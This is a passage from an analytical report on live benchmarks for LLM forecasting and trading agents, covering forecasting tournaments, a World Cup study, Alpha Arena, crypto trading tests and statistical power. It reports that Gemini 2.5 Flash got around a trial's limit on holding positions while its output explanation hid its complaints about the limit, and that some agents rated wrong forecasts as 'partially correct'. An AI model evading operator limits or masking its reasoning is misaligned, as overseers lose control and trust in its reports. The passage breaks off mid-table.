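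Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is unconvincing for Cassi, because the organisers chose its system in July for leading the leaderboard, and most of the same forecasts were probably still in the August data, so selection still lowers its p-value. The superforecasters' result is more credible because they were in the benchmark from the start, though it rests on 57 questions from one day.

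Close agreement with a market price doesn't prove copying. Two good forecasters who read the same news will often agree, and half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for disagreement. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some wrote that they had used it. Using a price is sensible if the aim is an accurate forecast, but it is a problem when a buyer wants to know how the agent will do on a question that has no market, such as whether a particular supplier will deliver on time.

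The dataset questions provide a partial check because they have no market price, but they favor software, which can look up long data series and calculate how often something has happened more easily than people can. Good Judgment's summary of a *Financial Times* test, which was a replay rather than a live contest, is consistent with the market results. An AI system matched the market but did not beat it on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024, and its explanation for one forecast shows that it had relied heavily on market-based information.

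### FutureX and Prophet Arena

Two other live benchmarks, FutureX and Prophet Arena, differ mainly in what the agent has to do for itself. FutureX releases questions in weekly batches at several levels of difficulty, and agents research them on the open web. Wang and colleagues note that it doesn't measure calibration, which is how well stated probabilities match the frequency of events. An agent that is 55% sure of its answer therefore gets the same credit as one that is 95% sure. Prophet Arena does measure calibration. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a live design of this kind in which GPT-4o retrieves news articles for the forecasting models. If every model receives the same articles, the scores reflect judgement more than skill at searching.

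Letting agents search for themselves is more realistic, but it exposes them to bad evidence. Tan and colleagues had 47 specialists check 500 pieces of evidence that a search agent had collected for forecasts. The agent had the publication date right for only 61% of them. When two further models checked each item and discarded it unless they agreed, the share with correct dates rose to 81%, but 1.6% of the remaining items still contained fabrications. An agent in a live tournament can't find a leaked answer, but it can still mistake an old report for fresh news or act on an event that never happened. The audit didn't measure how much worse bad evidence made the forecasts. It also didn't include pages planted to mislead agents, which would be a particular risk on questions where people have money at stake.

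### Four agents at the 2026 World Cup

Prices and outcomes arrive especially quickly in sport. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok in Expert Mode forecast all 104 matches between 11 June and 19 July. The team used the consumer versions with web search and gave all four the same prompts.

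About 24 hours before each match, the agent searched for news, gave probabilities for a win by each side and for a draw, and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. After the match, it received only the final score and had to assess its own forecast. To avoid ambiguity, the team used the result after 90 minutes, so a knockout match decided by a penalty shootout counted as a draw. The team also converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities by removing their margin of about 5%, and scored these probabilities as a fifth forecaster.

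The agents agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of the matches. In the other eight matches, three agents agreed and one chose a different outcome, and the market was close to even. Each agent's probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

| | Correct picks | Brier score | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.806 |
| ChatGPT | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.814 |
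| Gemini | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.820 |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.803 |
| Market | 68.3% | 0.4688 | 0.807 |

The Brier scores here add up the squared differences between forecast and result for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome one-third would score 0.667. Logarithmic loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, and lower is better for both measures. No agent had a better Brier score than the market, but Claude and Grok had slightly lower logarithmic losses. The order of the top three therefore depends on the scoring rule, and Claude and Grok are best treated as level with the market. The market was at a small disadvantage in the knockout matches, because the team used bookmakers' opening odds while the agents could read later news and odds.

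Calibration varied somewhat more between the agents. All four were underconfident, meaning that their favourites won more often than they had predicted. The average gap was about 7 percentage points for Gemini and 12 for Claude. Part of this was luck in the tournament, because the market was underconfident too. Teams with a market probability of about 62% won 78% of the time.

The agents differed much more in how they bet and how they judged themselves.

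| | Bets | Total staked | Return | Bets against the market's favourite outcome | Wrong picks that it called "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 73 | $1,519 | −18.1% | 58% | 49% |
| ChatGPT | 55 | $1,471 | +8.0% | 36% | 36% |
| Gemini | 103 | $8,660 | +3.7% | 14% | 86% |
| Grok | 104 | $6,305 | +10.3% | 5% | 61% |

Claude mentioned the betting market in every forecast but bet against the market's favourite more often than not, and tended to stake more when it was less confident. Gemini mentioned the market in only 12% of its forecasts and staked an average of $84. Grok nearly always backed the favourite and staked more when it was more confident. Betting $100 on the market's favourite in every match, which requires no skill, would have made $1,041, or 10%, because favourites did unusually well.

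Ding and colleagues conclude that betting against the market was unprofitable for every agent, but in their own figures Grok made 33% on such bets, although it placed only five. The other differences in profit are also weak evidence. If a typical Claude bet won a third of the time and paid three times the stake, the return on 73 equal bets would have a standard error of about 17 percentage points, so Claude's 18% loss would be only about one standard error from zero. Backing an underdog can also be reasonable if the odds are generous enough. The study gives much better evidence about the agents' betting habits, which showed up in dozens of separate decisions, than about which habits are profitable.

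The self-assessments need similar caution. ChatGPT labeled only 36% of its wrong picks incorrect and 55% partially correct, whereas Gemini labeled 86% of its wrong picks incorrect. This difference matters to developers who use an agent's own report to decide what happens next. But "partially correct" can be a fair description of a probability forecast even when the pick was wrong. For example, a forecast that gives one team a 55% chance of winning and a draw 25% is not plainly wrong if the match is drawn.

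## Live trading competitions

The World Cup agents bet at published odds, so their returns depended only on what they backed and how much they staked. An agent that trades in a market also needs someone to take the other side of each order, and it may not get the price it saw when it decided to trade. Since 2025, several groups have had language models trade in real time, some with real money, but none of these contests has produced convincing evidence of skill.

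### From a decision to a return

Alpha Arena is a trading contest between language models, run by a company called Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how each agent traded in the first season:

1. Every two to three minutes, software sends the model a prompt. It contains recent prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies, indicators calculated from them, such as moving averages, and the state of the account, including its cash, open positions and Sharpe ratio so far. The model gets no news.
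2. The model decides whether to open a position, keep it or close it. For a new position it chooses the coin, the direction, the amount and the leverage. It also sets an exit plan, with one price for taking the profit and another for cutting the loss.
3. The software sends the order to an exchange called Hyperliquid, where other traders fill it.
4. The exchange closes the position automatically if the price reaches either of the two limits. Otherwise the model reviews the position at the next prompt.

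The agents traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and have no expiry date. Traders can bet on a rise or a fall, and they deposit only part of the position's value. With 20-fold leverage, the deposit is 5% of that value, so a 1% price move produces a gain or loss equal to 20% of the deposit.

Nof1 published one trade in full. On the morning of 19 October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and bought futures on 0.62 bitcoin with 20-fold leverage, so a deposit of about $3,350 controlled a position of about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000 or, if the price fell, at $106,361. Over almost 16 hours, the model received 443 more prompts and kept the position each time, until bitcoin reached $111,000. The 2.8% rise in price earned it about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. Selling at $106,361 would have lost about 10% of the account.

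The prompt had shown a price of $107,982.50, but the order was filled at $108,026. This difference, called slippage, cost $27. It arises partly because the market moves while the model is working and partly because buyers pay slightly more than sellers receive. Fees usually matter more, because exchanges charge them on the whole position, not just the deposit. Another exchange, OKX, charged 0.05% per order for such contracts in 2026. At that rate, opening and closing this position would cost $68, and an agent that did this once a day for 17 days would pay about 11% of its account in fees.

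Delay is especially costly for an agent that trades on news. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a simple rule that bought a US stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When trades used the closing price on the day of the headline, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed. When trades used the next opening price instead, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

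A live contest prevents the mistake of letting an agent buy at a past price. Paper trading prevents it too, but Nof1 chose real money because a simulator doesn't reproduce how other traders respond to an agent's orders. Some of those traders are better informed than the agent and are most willing to sell to it when they expect the price to fall.

### Alpha Arena's first season

Six models started with $10,000 each. The contest began on the evening of 17 October 2025 in New York (18 October in Asia) and ended on 3 November. Two models finished ahead and four lost heavily, but sources report different final balances. The first column of figures is the starting $10,000 plus the profit or loss given in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The second column is from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*.

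| Model | Balance according to Protos | Balance according to ForkLog |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog attributes its figures to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, but adds that the contest's website showed worse results. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, which cites the organisers, puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%. That fits the first column (62.7%) but not the second (58.7%), so the first is probably right. In both columns, the six accounts together lost between 28% and 30% of their money.

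On 27 October, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (2025), an independent blog post, describes simulated traders that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. About 10% of them did as well as the best model had done by that date.

Even that figure makes the models look too good, because the best model was picked from six. If six random traders acted independently, at least one would do that well in about 47% of contests. The true chance is probably lower, because all six traded the same coins and would often have won or lost together. But 27 October was the high point of the contest, and picking the best day makes a good result by luck more likely. By the end, the models' results looked much like the random traders'.

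Fees substantially affected the results. According to Protos, Qwen made $2,232 after paying $1,654 in fees. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, almost a quarter of its loss. Claude lost 31% despite making only 38 trades.

The contest provides better evidence about how the models trade than about how well they trade. Nof1 observed thousands of their decisions in the contest and in earlier trial runs, and some habits recurred. Claude hardly ever bet on prices falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the highest confidence, while GPT-5 reported the lowest. The confidence that models reported seemed unrelated to their results.

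However, some of the behaviour depended on the prompt. In early trials the agents traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require exit plans, encourage fewer and larger positions, and allow leverage. An early version listed prices from newest to oldest, and several models read them in reverse even though the prompt explained the order. The contest therefore tested the models with one prompt, and Nof1 saw rankings change from run to run even without such mistakes.

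In another trial, Nof1 let the model hold its positions no more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by issuing a command that set a new trading plan, then holding again. Its private reasoning contained complaints about the limit, but the explanation in its output was neutral. An account balance would not have shown this, so the logs of a live contest can be more useful than its ranking.

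### Later contests

Nof1 started a second contest, Season 1.5, on 19 November 2025. ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) describes eight models trading US stocks in four parallel competitions. One gave them news and a memory, one emphasised preserving capital, one showed them their rivals' results, and one required high leverage on every trade. Each model had $10,000 in each competition, making $320,000 across all eight models. In the high-leverage competition, Gemini 3 Pro was up 17% by the second day, while DeepSeek had lost more than 10%.

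SUI Group, which invested in Nof1, announced in May 2026 that the models had finished in profit in only six of 32 sets of results. SUI Group says the figure covers both seasons, but it may cover only Season 1.5, in which eight models in four competitions produced 32 sets of results. These results are far from independent, because all the accounts traded the same market during the same two weeks. SUI Group sees the losses as confirmation that general-purpose models need special training to trade. This may be true, but no specially trained model took part, so the contests didn't test it. Nof1 was planning to enter its own models in Season 2.

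The University of Hong Kong ran a longer test, described in its business school's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Ten models traded currencies starting in April 2026, with the same tools, data and leverage settings.

| Contest | Market | Duration | Starting money per account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, Season 1 | Cryptocurrency futures | 17 days | $10,000, real | 2 of 6 accounts made a profit |
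| Alpha Arena, Season 1.5 | US stocks | About two weeks | $10,000, real | Probably 6 of 32 accounts made a profit |
| Hong Kong test | Mainly currencies, also a stock index and precious metals | Six weeks | $100,000 | From +9.9% (Qwen) to −15.1% (DeepSeek) |

The school described the Hong Kong test as live trading in its announcement but didn't specify whether the $100,000 was real money. The announcement is also inconsistent about the winner, as one passage credits Kimi K2.5 instead of Qwen with the best return. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, compared with 500 to 800 for the three most profitable models and about 200 for Grok. Frequent trading didn't lead to higher profits in this test, which is consistent with the Alpha Arena results, though ten accounts are too few to establish a general rule.

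HKU Business School concludes that models which excel at reasoning or coding don't necessarily trade best. The evidence is weak because each model had only one account, and luck alone could produce a ranking that doesn't match other tests. Wang ran the same models several times in a backtest on US stocks. Two runs of one model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 period were 8.7 points apart. The Hong Kong team would have needed several accounts per model to distinguish skill from luck.

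An agent's design, meaning the software around the model, can matter more than the model. Agent Market Arena, a continuous test on cryptocurrencies and stocks, combined four agent designs with five language models. The designs ranged from aggressive to cautious in their behavior, and the choice of design affected the outcome more than the choice of model. Alpha Arena's first season and the Hong Kong test gave every model the same software, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how a model would do with a different design.

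Other benchmarks, including AI-Trader, DeepFund and LiveTradeBench, have language models trade on new data as it arrives. But a live result alone doesn't show how wrong a backtest would have been.

### From backtest to real money

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, tested trading methods in a backtest, then in paper trading, then with real money. They used ten large cryptocurrencies on the exchange OKX and compared the results with buying and holding bitcoin.

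They started with 32 methods. Twenty-four were conventional machine-learning models, which predicted each coin's return from 52 indicators based on past prices and volumes, then bought the coins with the highest predicted returns. Two used reinforcement learning; they had learned by trial and error when to trade, and traded only ether. The other six used language models. DeepSeek and Qwen received prices and account data in a prompt, FinGPT rated the sentiment of news, and the agents FinMem, FinAgent and TradingAgents combined prices with news.

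The team trained the machine-learning models on data from 2021 to 2023 and used data from 2024 to choose their settings. It then backtested all 32 methods on data from 2025. Of the 24 machine-learning models, 23 made a profit, with returns of up to 72%, while the other eight methods all lost money.

Fourteen methods went on to paper trading from 4 June to 21 September 2026. The results almost reversed the pattern. Only two of the eight chosen machine-learning models made money, while all six methods from the other families did. The team also backtested the same 14 methods over those dates. The table shows median returns.

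| | Backtest, 2025 | Backtest, summer 2026 | Paper trading, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight machine-learning models | +36.0% | −17.4% | −9.8% |
| Six other methods | −30.9% | +9.4% | +13.2% |
| Holding bitcoin | −7.6% | +30.4% | +30.4% |

(The paper's text gives −29.9% for the six other methods in 2025, but the median of its individual results is −30.9%.) The first column covers a year and the others only 110 days, so their returns aren't directly comparable in size. The middle column is still the most informative, because the machine-learning models already lost money there, in a simulation of summer 2026. They did slightly better in paper trading, so the fall from +36.0% came from the new dates, not from slow or expensive execution.

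### Why the winners of 2025 failed

Several things could explain why the models did worse on the new dates, and the study can't fully separate them. One is selection bias, since the team chose the eight models largely for their 2025 results. The median return of all 24 that year was 21%, so selection accounts for about 15 points of the 36% figure. But if selection bias were the only cause, the eight should have fallen back towards their family's average rather than to a loss.

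The whole family of models may also have been lucky in 2025. All 24 used the same indicators, chose from the same ten coins and could only bet on rising prices, so they would tend to win and lose together. The 23 profitable results are therefore closer to one success than to 23 independent ones. Alternatively, the patterns the models had learned may have been real and later disappeared. One year and one summer of data are too little to distinguish overfitting from a change in the market. The team could narrow the question with little extra work by running the other 16 machine-learning models on the summer data. If those did as badly as the chosen eight, the way the eight were selected would not explain their poor results.

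Some of the losses may have come from trading fees rather than wrong predictions. A model called TabNet lost 51% in paper trading while bitcoin rose by 30%. Its Sharpe ratio was −8.3, which means the account shrank steadily, as it would if the model kept paying fees. At OKX's rate of 0.10% per order, selling and replacing the whole portfolio three times a day would cost 48% of its value over 110 days. Without the number of trades, this explanation is only a guess.

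Overfitting can't explain why the other six methods improved, because it makes later results worse. The rising market probably helped. The setup also changed, although Yu and colleagues write that each method's configuration stayed the same. In the 2025 backtest, DeepSeek and Qwen traded only bitcoin futures with 10-fold leverage, and lost 43% and 69%. In paper trading they traded several coins with 2-fold leverage, and the software limited each coin to 15% of the account. The 2025 losses may therefore be due more to the leverage than to the models. The DeepSeek backtest also switched model versions partway through.

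The six methods' profits were also modest for that summer. Only three of the 14 methods beat holding bitcoin: Qwen, MacroHFT (a reinforcement-learning system) and LSTM (a neural network for sequential data). The paper-trading results don't include TradingAgents, which had lost the least of the three agents in the 2025 backtest.

### How much execution matters

The study is better suited to measuring execution, because it compares backtests and paper trading over the same dates. Returns in the two settings differed by an average of 6.25 percentage points, and 10 of the 14 methods did better in paper trading. Qwen had the largest gap, returning 37.8% in paper trading and 11.4% in the backtest.

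Execution doesn't account for all of that 26-point gap. A language model can decide differently each time it sees the same data, and the team averaged its language-model backtests over three runs but ran paper trading only once, so Qwen may have had a lucky run. The machine-learning models used a fixed random seed, so their gaps, which averaged 4.9 points, are a cleaner measure of the effect of execution.

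The average time from a decision to its execution was 19 seconds for the machine-learning models, about three minutes for the three methods that prompted a language model directly or used it to rate news, and almost nine minutes for the two agents. Slower methods didn't have larger gaps between backtest and paper trading, and the correlation between delay and the size of the gap was 0.05. This is plausible for methods that decide every few hours or once a day, because the price is about as likely to move in their favour during the delay as against them. A delay would probably do more harm to an agent that reacts to news, as it did to the earnings rule.

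### Four weeks with real money

For the last stage, the team picked the four methods with the highest alpha in paper trading up to 23 August. Alpha is the return beyond what a method's exposure to the market, here bitcoin, would explain. It can be a poor guide for volatile strategies because it is based on average returns. An account that gains 50% and then loses 50% has an average return of zero but has lost a quarter of its value. In the 2025 backtest, DeepSeek had the highest alpha of all 32 methods, 278%, but lost 43% of its money.

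The four methods traded real money from 24 August to 21 September while their paper accounts continued. The first column of the table is calculated from the published paper-account returns for the whole summer and for the last four weeks.

| Method | Paper, before being chosen | Backtest, last four weeks | Paper, last four weeks | Real money, last four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | +34.7% | −2.3% | −0.5% | −0.3% |
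| XGBoost (decision trees) | +27.1% | −3.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| Qwen | +25.1% | +6.2% | +10.1% | +3.7% |
| TRA (several neural predictors) | +8.8% | −9.2% | −10.8% | −14.7% |
| Holding bitcoin | +16.8% | +11.6% | +11.6% | +11.6% |

No method beat bitcoin with real money, and only Qwen made a profit. In the four weeks after the team chose them, all four methods trailed bitcoin even in their paper accounts, so real trading wasn't the main reason they fell short. Three of the four had been well ahead of bitcoin before they were chosen. Selection bias would produce this reversal, since each method had been chosen partly for a lucky start. But a single month of rising prices could also make methods that hold less bitcoin trail it, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

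Three of the four methods earned less with real money than in their paper accounts, and the average shortfall was 2.8 points over the four weeks. More than half of this came from Qwen, which fell short by 6.4 points. The average gap between the intended price and the price obtained was about six times as large with real money as on paper. The study's text gives the live gap as 1.86%, but its table gives it as 1.86 per mille, or 0.19%. The smaller figure is more believable, because paying 1.86% extra on every order would have ruined any method that traded often.

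Yu and colleagues conclude that paper trading approximates live results better than a backtest does. Paper trading returns differed from live returns by an average of 2.9 points, only slightly less than the 3.2 points for the backtest, and for Qwen the backtest was closer. The study also reports that paper trading halved the gap for alpha and the Sharpe ratio, but some of the published Sharpe ratios can't be right. LSTM's live ratio is given as −4.88, although it lost only 0.3% with real money. A loss that small could produce such a ratio only if the account's value had barely fluctuated, but at one point it had fallen 7.7% from its peak.

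## How much time, data and money a live test needs

Yu and colleagues traded real money for only four weeks, which is far too short to tell a skilled agent from a lucky one. A live test has to run longer when its scores are noisier, and trading returns are much noisier than forecasting scores. The sample sizes below are illustrative and, unless stated otherwise, assume independent returns or questions, so real tests will usually need more data.

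### How long a trading record has to be

As in a backtest, the annual Sharpe ratio of a live record has a standard error of about 1/√*y*, where *y* is the length of the record in years. Alpha Arena's first season lasted 17 days, or 0.047 years, so the standard error was about 4.6. For a true ratio of 1 to be two standard errors above zero, the standard error has to fall to 0.5, which takes about four years.

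| Length of record | Standard error of the annual Sharpe ratio | Ratio needed to stand two standard errors above zero |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days (Alpha Arena, first season) | 4.6 | 9.3 |
| Six weeks (Hong Kong test) | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 110 days (paper trading by Yu and colleagues) | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| One year | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Four years | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Backtests of real agents fit this rule well. Wang resampled the returns from 26 runs of about a year each to estimate the uncertainty in their Sharpe ratios. The median 95% confidence interval was 3.9 wide, which is what a standard error of 1 implies.

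Trading every three minutes instead of every day doesn't shorten the time a live test needs, because the average return depends on the account's starting and ending values, however many trades it makes in between. A larger account doesn't shorten it either, since the Sharpe ratio is the same for $10,000 as for $10 million if trades are proportional to account size.

The probabilistic Sharpe ratio gives a more exact length. For 95% confidence, the measured ratio SR has to exceed the benchmark SR* by at least 1.645 standard errors. Solving for the number of periods T gives the minimum track record length of Bailey and López de Prado:

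T = 1 + [1 − *s* × SR + (*k* − 1)/4 × SR²] × [1.645 / (SR − SR*)]²

As before, *s* is the skewness of the returns, *k* is their kurtosis, and both ratios are per period. *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017) converts the results to years. With normally distributed daily returns, a measured annual ratio of 1 takes 2.7 years to establish as better than zero. A ratio of 2 takes 0.7 years to establish as better than zero and 2.7 years as better than 1. With monthly returns that have moderately negative skewness and fat tails, establishing a ratio of 2 as better than 1 takes five years. For an index of technology hedge funds with a ratio of 0.23, showing that the ratio is above zero would take about 50 years.

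The formula treats the measured ratio as if it were the true one. An agent with a true ratio of 1 will have a measured ratio below 1 about half the time, so it has only about an even chance of passing after 2.7 years. For an 80% chance, the record has to last (1.645 + 0.84)², or 6.2 years.

Testers can get somewhat more information from the same days. Wang removed the part of each return that came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth. But the remaining return, or alpha, had a median standard error of 7.2% a year, so a single agent would have to beat the return explained by its exposures by about 14 points in a year to be distinguishable from chance. Wang also scored all 9,101 purchases and sales separately, which put the average advantage over the next five days between −0.30% and 0.09%. This estimate is much more precise, but trades on the same day are affected by the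 same news, so they aren't independent.

Running one agent in several live accounts averages out the model's randomness but not the effect of chance market movements, because all the accounts trade on the same days. A backtest can add other periods. Wang averaged 91 runs over three different markets, which narrowed the interval for the agents' mean alpha to between −4.7% and 0.1% a year.

### How many forecasts it takes

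Forecasting tests gather evidence faster because hundreds of questions can resolve in the same few months. The most efficient design gives two agents the same questions and subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over *n* questions has a standard error of 0.1/√*n*. For a gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

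*n* = (2 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 400 questions.

Again, an agent whose true advantage is exactly 0.01 would pass only half the time. Raising its chance to 80% takes about 800 questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, show where the standard deviation comes from. Let *b* be the market's probability, *p* the agent's, *q* the true probability and *y* the outcome, 0 or 1. The agent's advantage on one question is

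(*b* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = *b*² − *p*² − 2*y*(*b* − *p*)

Only the last term is random, so the variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². When *q* is 0.5, the standard deviation is the gap between the two forecasts. A standard deviation of 0.1 therefore describes forecasters who differ by ten percentage points on questions with even odds. If an agent copies the market, the variance is zero, but its advantage is also always zero, so the test can't reveal any skill.

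Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume a gap of 15 points and require an 80% chance of detecting the advantage with a one-sided 5% test:

| True advantage over the market, in Brier points | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5,567 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.05 | 56 |

In a simulated contest of about 350 questions, three of the artificial agents had information about the true probabilities. They finished 0.003 to 0.005 points ahead of the market, but none of these leads was statistically significant.

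Results from ForecastBench suggest that 0.1 is a realistic standard deviation for the per-question difference in scores. In 2024, Karger and colleagues compared superforecasters with the best language model on 200 questions and found an average gap of 0.026, with a p-value below 0.001. If the 200 differences were independent, their standard deviation was at most about 0.11. This check is rough because some questions asked for forecasts at several dates.

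Smaller gaps take more time or money to detect when people are involved. Metaculus has its Pro Forecasters answer only about 100 questions per season. In spring 2026, the 95% interval for the gap between the Pros and the bots was 7.3 points wide. Halving that width takes four times as many questions, or four seasons (16 months), unless Metaculus pays the Pros to answer more.

### Questions that share causes

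If an election decides twenty questions at once, those questions are worth much less than twenty independent ones. For *n* questions in groups of *m*, with a correlation of ρ between any two score differences in the same group, the effective sample size is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If 400 questions fall into 40 groups of ten and ρ is 0.2, they are worth 400/2.8, or about 143 independent questions. The tester needs 1,120 such questions to match 400 independent ones. If a single cause links every question, *m* equals *n* and the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. In that case, with a ρ of 0.01, 400 questions are worth about 80 independent ones, and a million are worth no more than 100. The remedy is to spread questions over time rather than add more about the same month.

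When comparing two agents, the correlation that matters is between their score differences across questions, not between the outcomes. If both agents are equally wrong about an election, their scores fall by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. But if one was more confident in the wrong result, it scores worse than the other on every question that depended on the election.

Counting forecasts instead of questions overstates the amount of independent evidence. According to ForecastBench (2025), each model submitted about 11,250 forecasts per round at the time, because many questions required forecasts for eight dates or for every combination of two outcomes. If the score differences at any two of the eight dates have a correlation of 0.5, the eight forecasts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

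Testers can sometimes estimate ρ from earlier results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used the results of ten past SWE-bench Verified entries to predict how much the score on a 40-task test would vary if the tasks came from only a few of the benchmark's 12 code repositories. For a typical entry among 119 others, the prediction was within 3% as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. A forecasting tournament could use its earlier rounds in the same way, but its organisers can't know which future event will affect many questions at once.

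### Comparison with a 500-task benchmark

Suppose two coding agents take a 500-task benchmark and get different results on 50 tasks. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √50/500, or 1.4 percentage points, so a gap of 2.8 points is two standard errors above zero. The tester knows the result as soon as the agents finish.

| Illustrative test | Smallest gap that equals two standard errors | Wait for outcomes |
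|---|---|---|
| 500 coding tasks, different results on 50 | 2.8 percentage points | None |
| 400 independent forecasts, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 Brier points | Weeks to months |
| 17 days of trading | Sharpe ratio of 9.3 | 17 days |
| Four years of trading | Sharpe ratio of 1.0 | Four years |

Results on benchmark tasks also share causes. In Qiu's data, the median correlation between results on tasks from the same repository was 0.034. Even with a correlation this small, 500 tasks split equally among 12 repositories would measure an agent's general ability only about as precisely as 210 tasks from separate projects. The real repositories differ in size, which lowers the equivalent number below 210. This matters for predicting how the agent will do on other projects, but not for comparing scores on these particular tasks.

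The effect is much larger for tasks written from a common template. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of one template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points if each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points if they came from ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

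Even a very large benchmark can't always separate adjacent models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared nine pairs of them on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs if the questions were independent, and six if questions on the same subject were correlated. Fixed benchmarks are therefore noisy too, but their noise is easier to reduce because the tester doesn't have to wait for events to happen.

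### Luck among many live entrants

Selection bias affects live contests too. Under the formula for the expected maximum, the best of six independent accounts without skill would show an annualized Sharpe ratio of about 6 after 17 days, and the best of 32 would show about 10 after two weeks. The ratios expected from luck alone are lower for Alpha Arena because its accounts' returns were partly correlated.

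Forecasting tournaments have many more entrants. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the leaders' confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 2.2 points. With that error, the scores of ten equally good bots with independent errors would typically span about 6.7 points by luck alone. The actual top ten spanned 5.7 points.

Repeated seasons give each entrant more chances to do well by luck. Metaculus holds 26 MiniBench contests a year. If a bot with no real advantage enters all of them and has a 5% chance of an impressive result in each, it has a 74% chance of at least one such result in a year. Organisers can also add trials. ForkLog reports that Nof1 planned to test several prompts and several variants of each model in parallel during its next season. This will help separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model, but if Nof1 publicises the best combination, every combination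 tested counts as a trial.

The same problem affects attempts to explain why some bots win. In a survey of about 42 bots, Metaculus tested 33 features for a link with performance. At the 5% level, one or two would look significant by luck, so Metaculus corrected for the number of features and treats the results mainly as ideas for further research.

Choosing the end date after seeing the results also creates selection bias, because the organiser can stop during a lucky run and publicise it. Alpha Arena's first season would have looked much more successful if it had ended a week earlier. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that AI trading contests tend to be short, perhaps because the models mostly lose, and that many organisers use them to launch other products. Announcing the end date in advance prevents this bias, but the tester must then keep waiting even when the answer is already clear.

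### Tests that allow continuous checking

Anytime-valid tests let the tester look at the results every day and stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, designed one called Promote for AI agents that keep inventing trading strategies. It works like a gambler who bets imaginary money that a strategy is profitable:

1. Before a strategy's test begins, the program freezes its code, settings and trading costs. It also gives the strategy a share π of a total testing budget of 1.
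2. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Each day, the program takes the strategy's return after costs and scales it to a number *Y* between −1 and 1. The wealth is then multiplied by 1 + λ*Y*, where λ is the fraction bet. With λ = 0.2 and *Y* = 0.5, wealth rises by 10%.
3. The program approves the strategy if the wealth ever reaches 1/(0.05 × π).
4. Any change to the strategy makes it a new one, which needs its own share of the budget and starts again from a wealth of 1. Dropping a strategy doesn't return its share.

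The best value of λ depends on the unknown size of the edge, so the program averages the results of five betting strategies that use different fractions between 2.5% and 35%.

For a single strategy, π is 1 and the threshold is 20. If the strategy never has an edge, every bet is at best fair, so the gambler's average final wealth can't exceed 1 under any stopping rule. If wealth reached 20 in more than 5% of cases, stopping there would push the average above 1. The chance of a false approval therefore stays at or below 5%, even if the tester checks forever. With 24 strategies and equal shares, each has to reach 480, which keeps the chance of even one false approval at or below 5%.

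Benhamou and colleagues tested Promote on 24 calendar rules, such as buying at the turn of the month. They took real returns from 2015 to 2026 and randomly reversed the sign of whole days, which removed any edge. An ordinary significance test, repeated every day, approved at least one worthless rule in 94.5% of 3,000 artificial histories. Promote approved none. In a harder experiment, an agent watched streams of random numbers and registered those that had recently done well. Repeated ordinary tests produced a false winner in 93% of cases. Applying the single-strategy threshold of 20 to every candidate reduced this to 18%, and using Promote reduced it to 1.8%.

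The price is a long wait. The team added an artificial edge to one rule and measured how often Promote found it within the 11.4 years of data:

| Annual edge before costs | Chance of approval | Median wait if approved |
|---|---|---|
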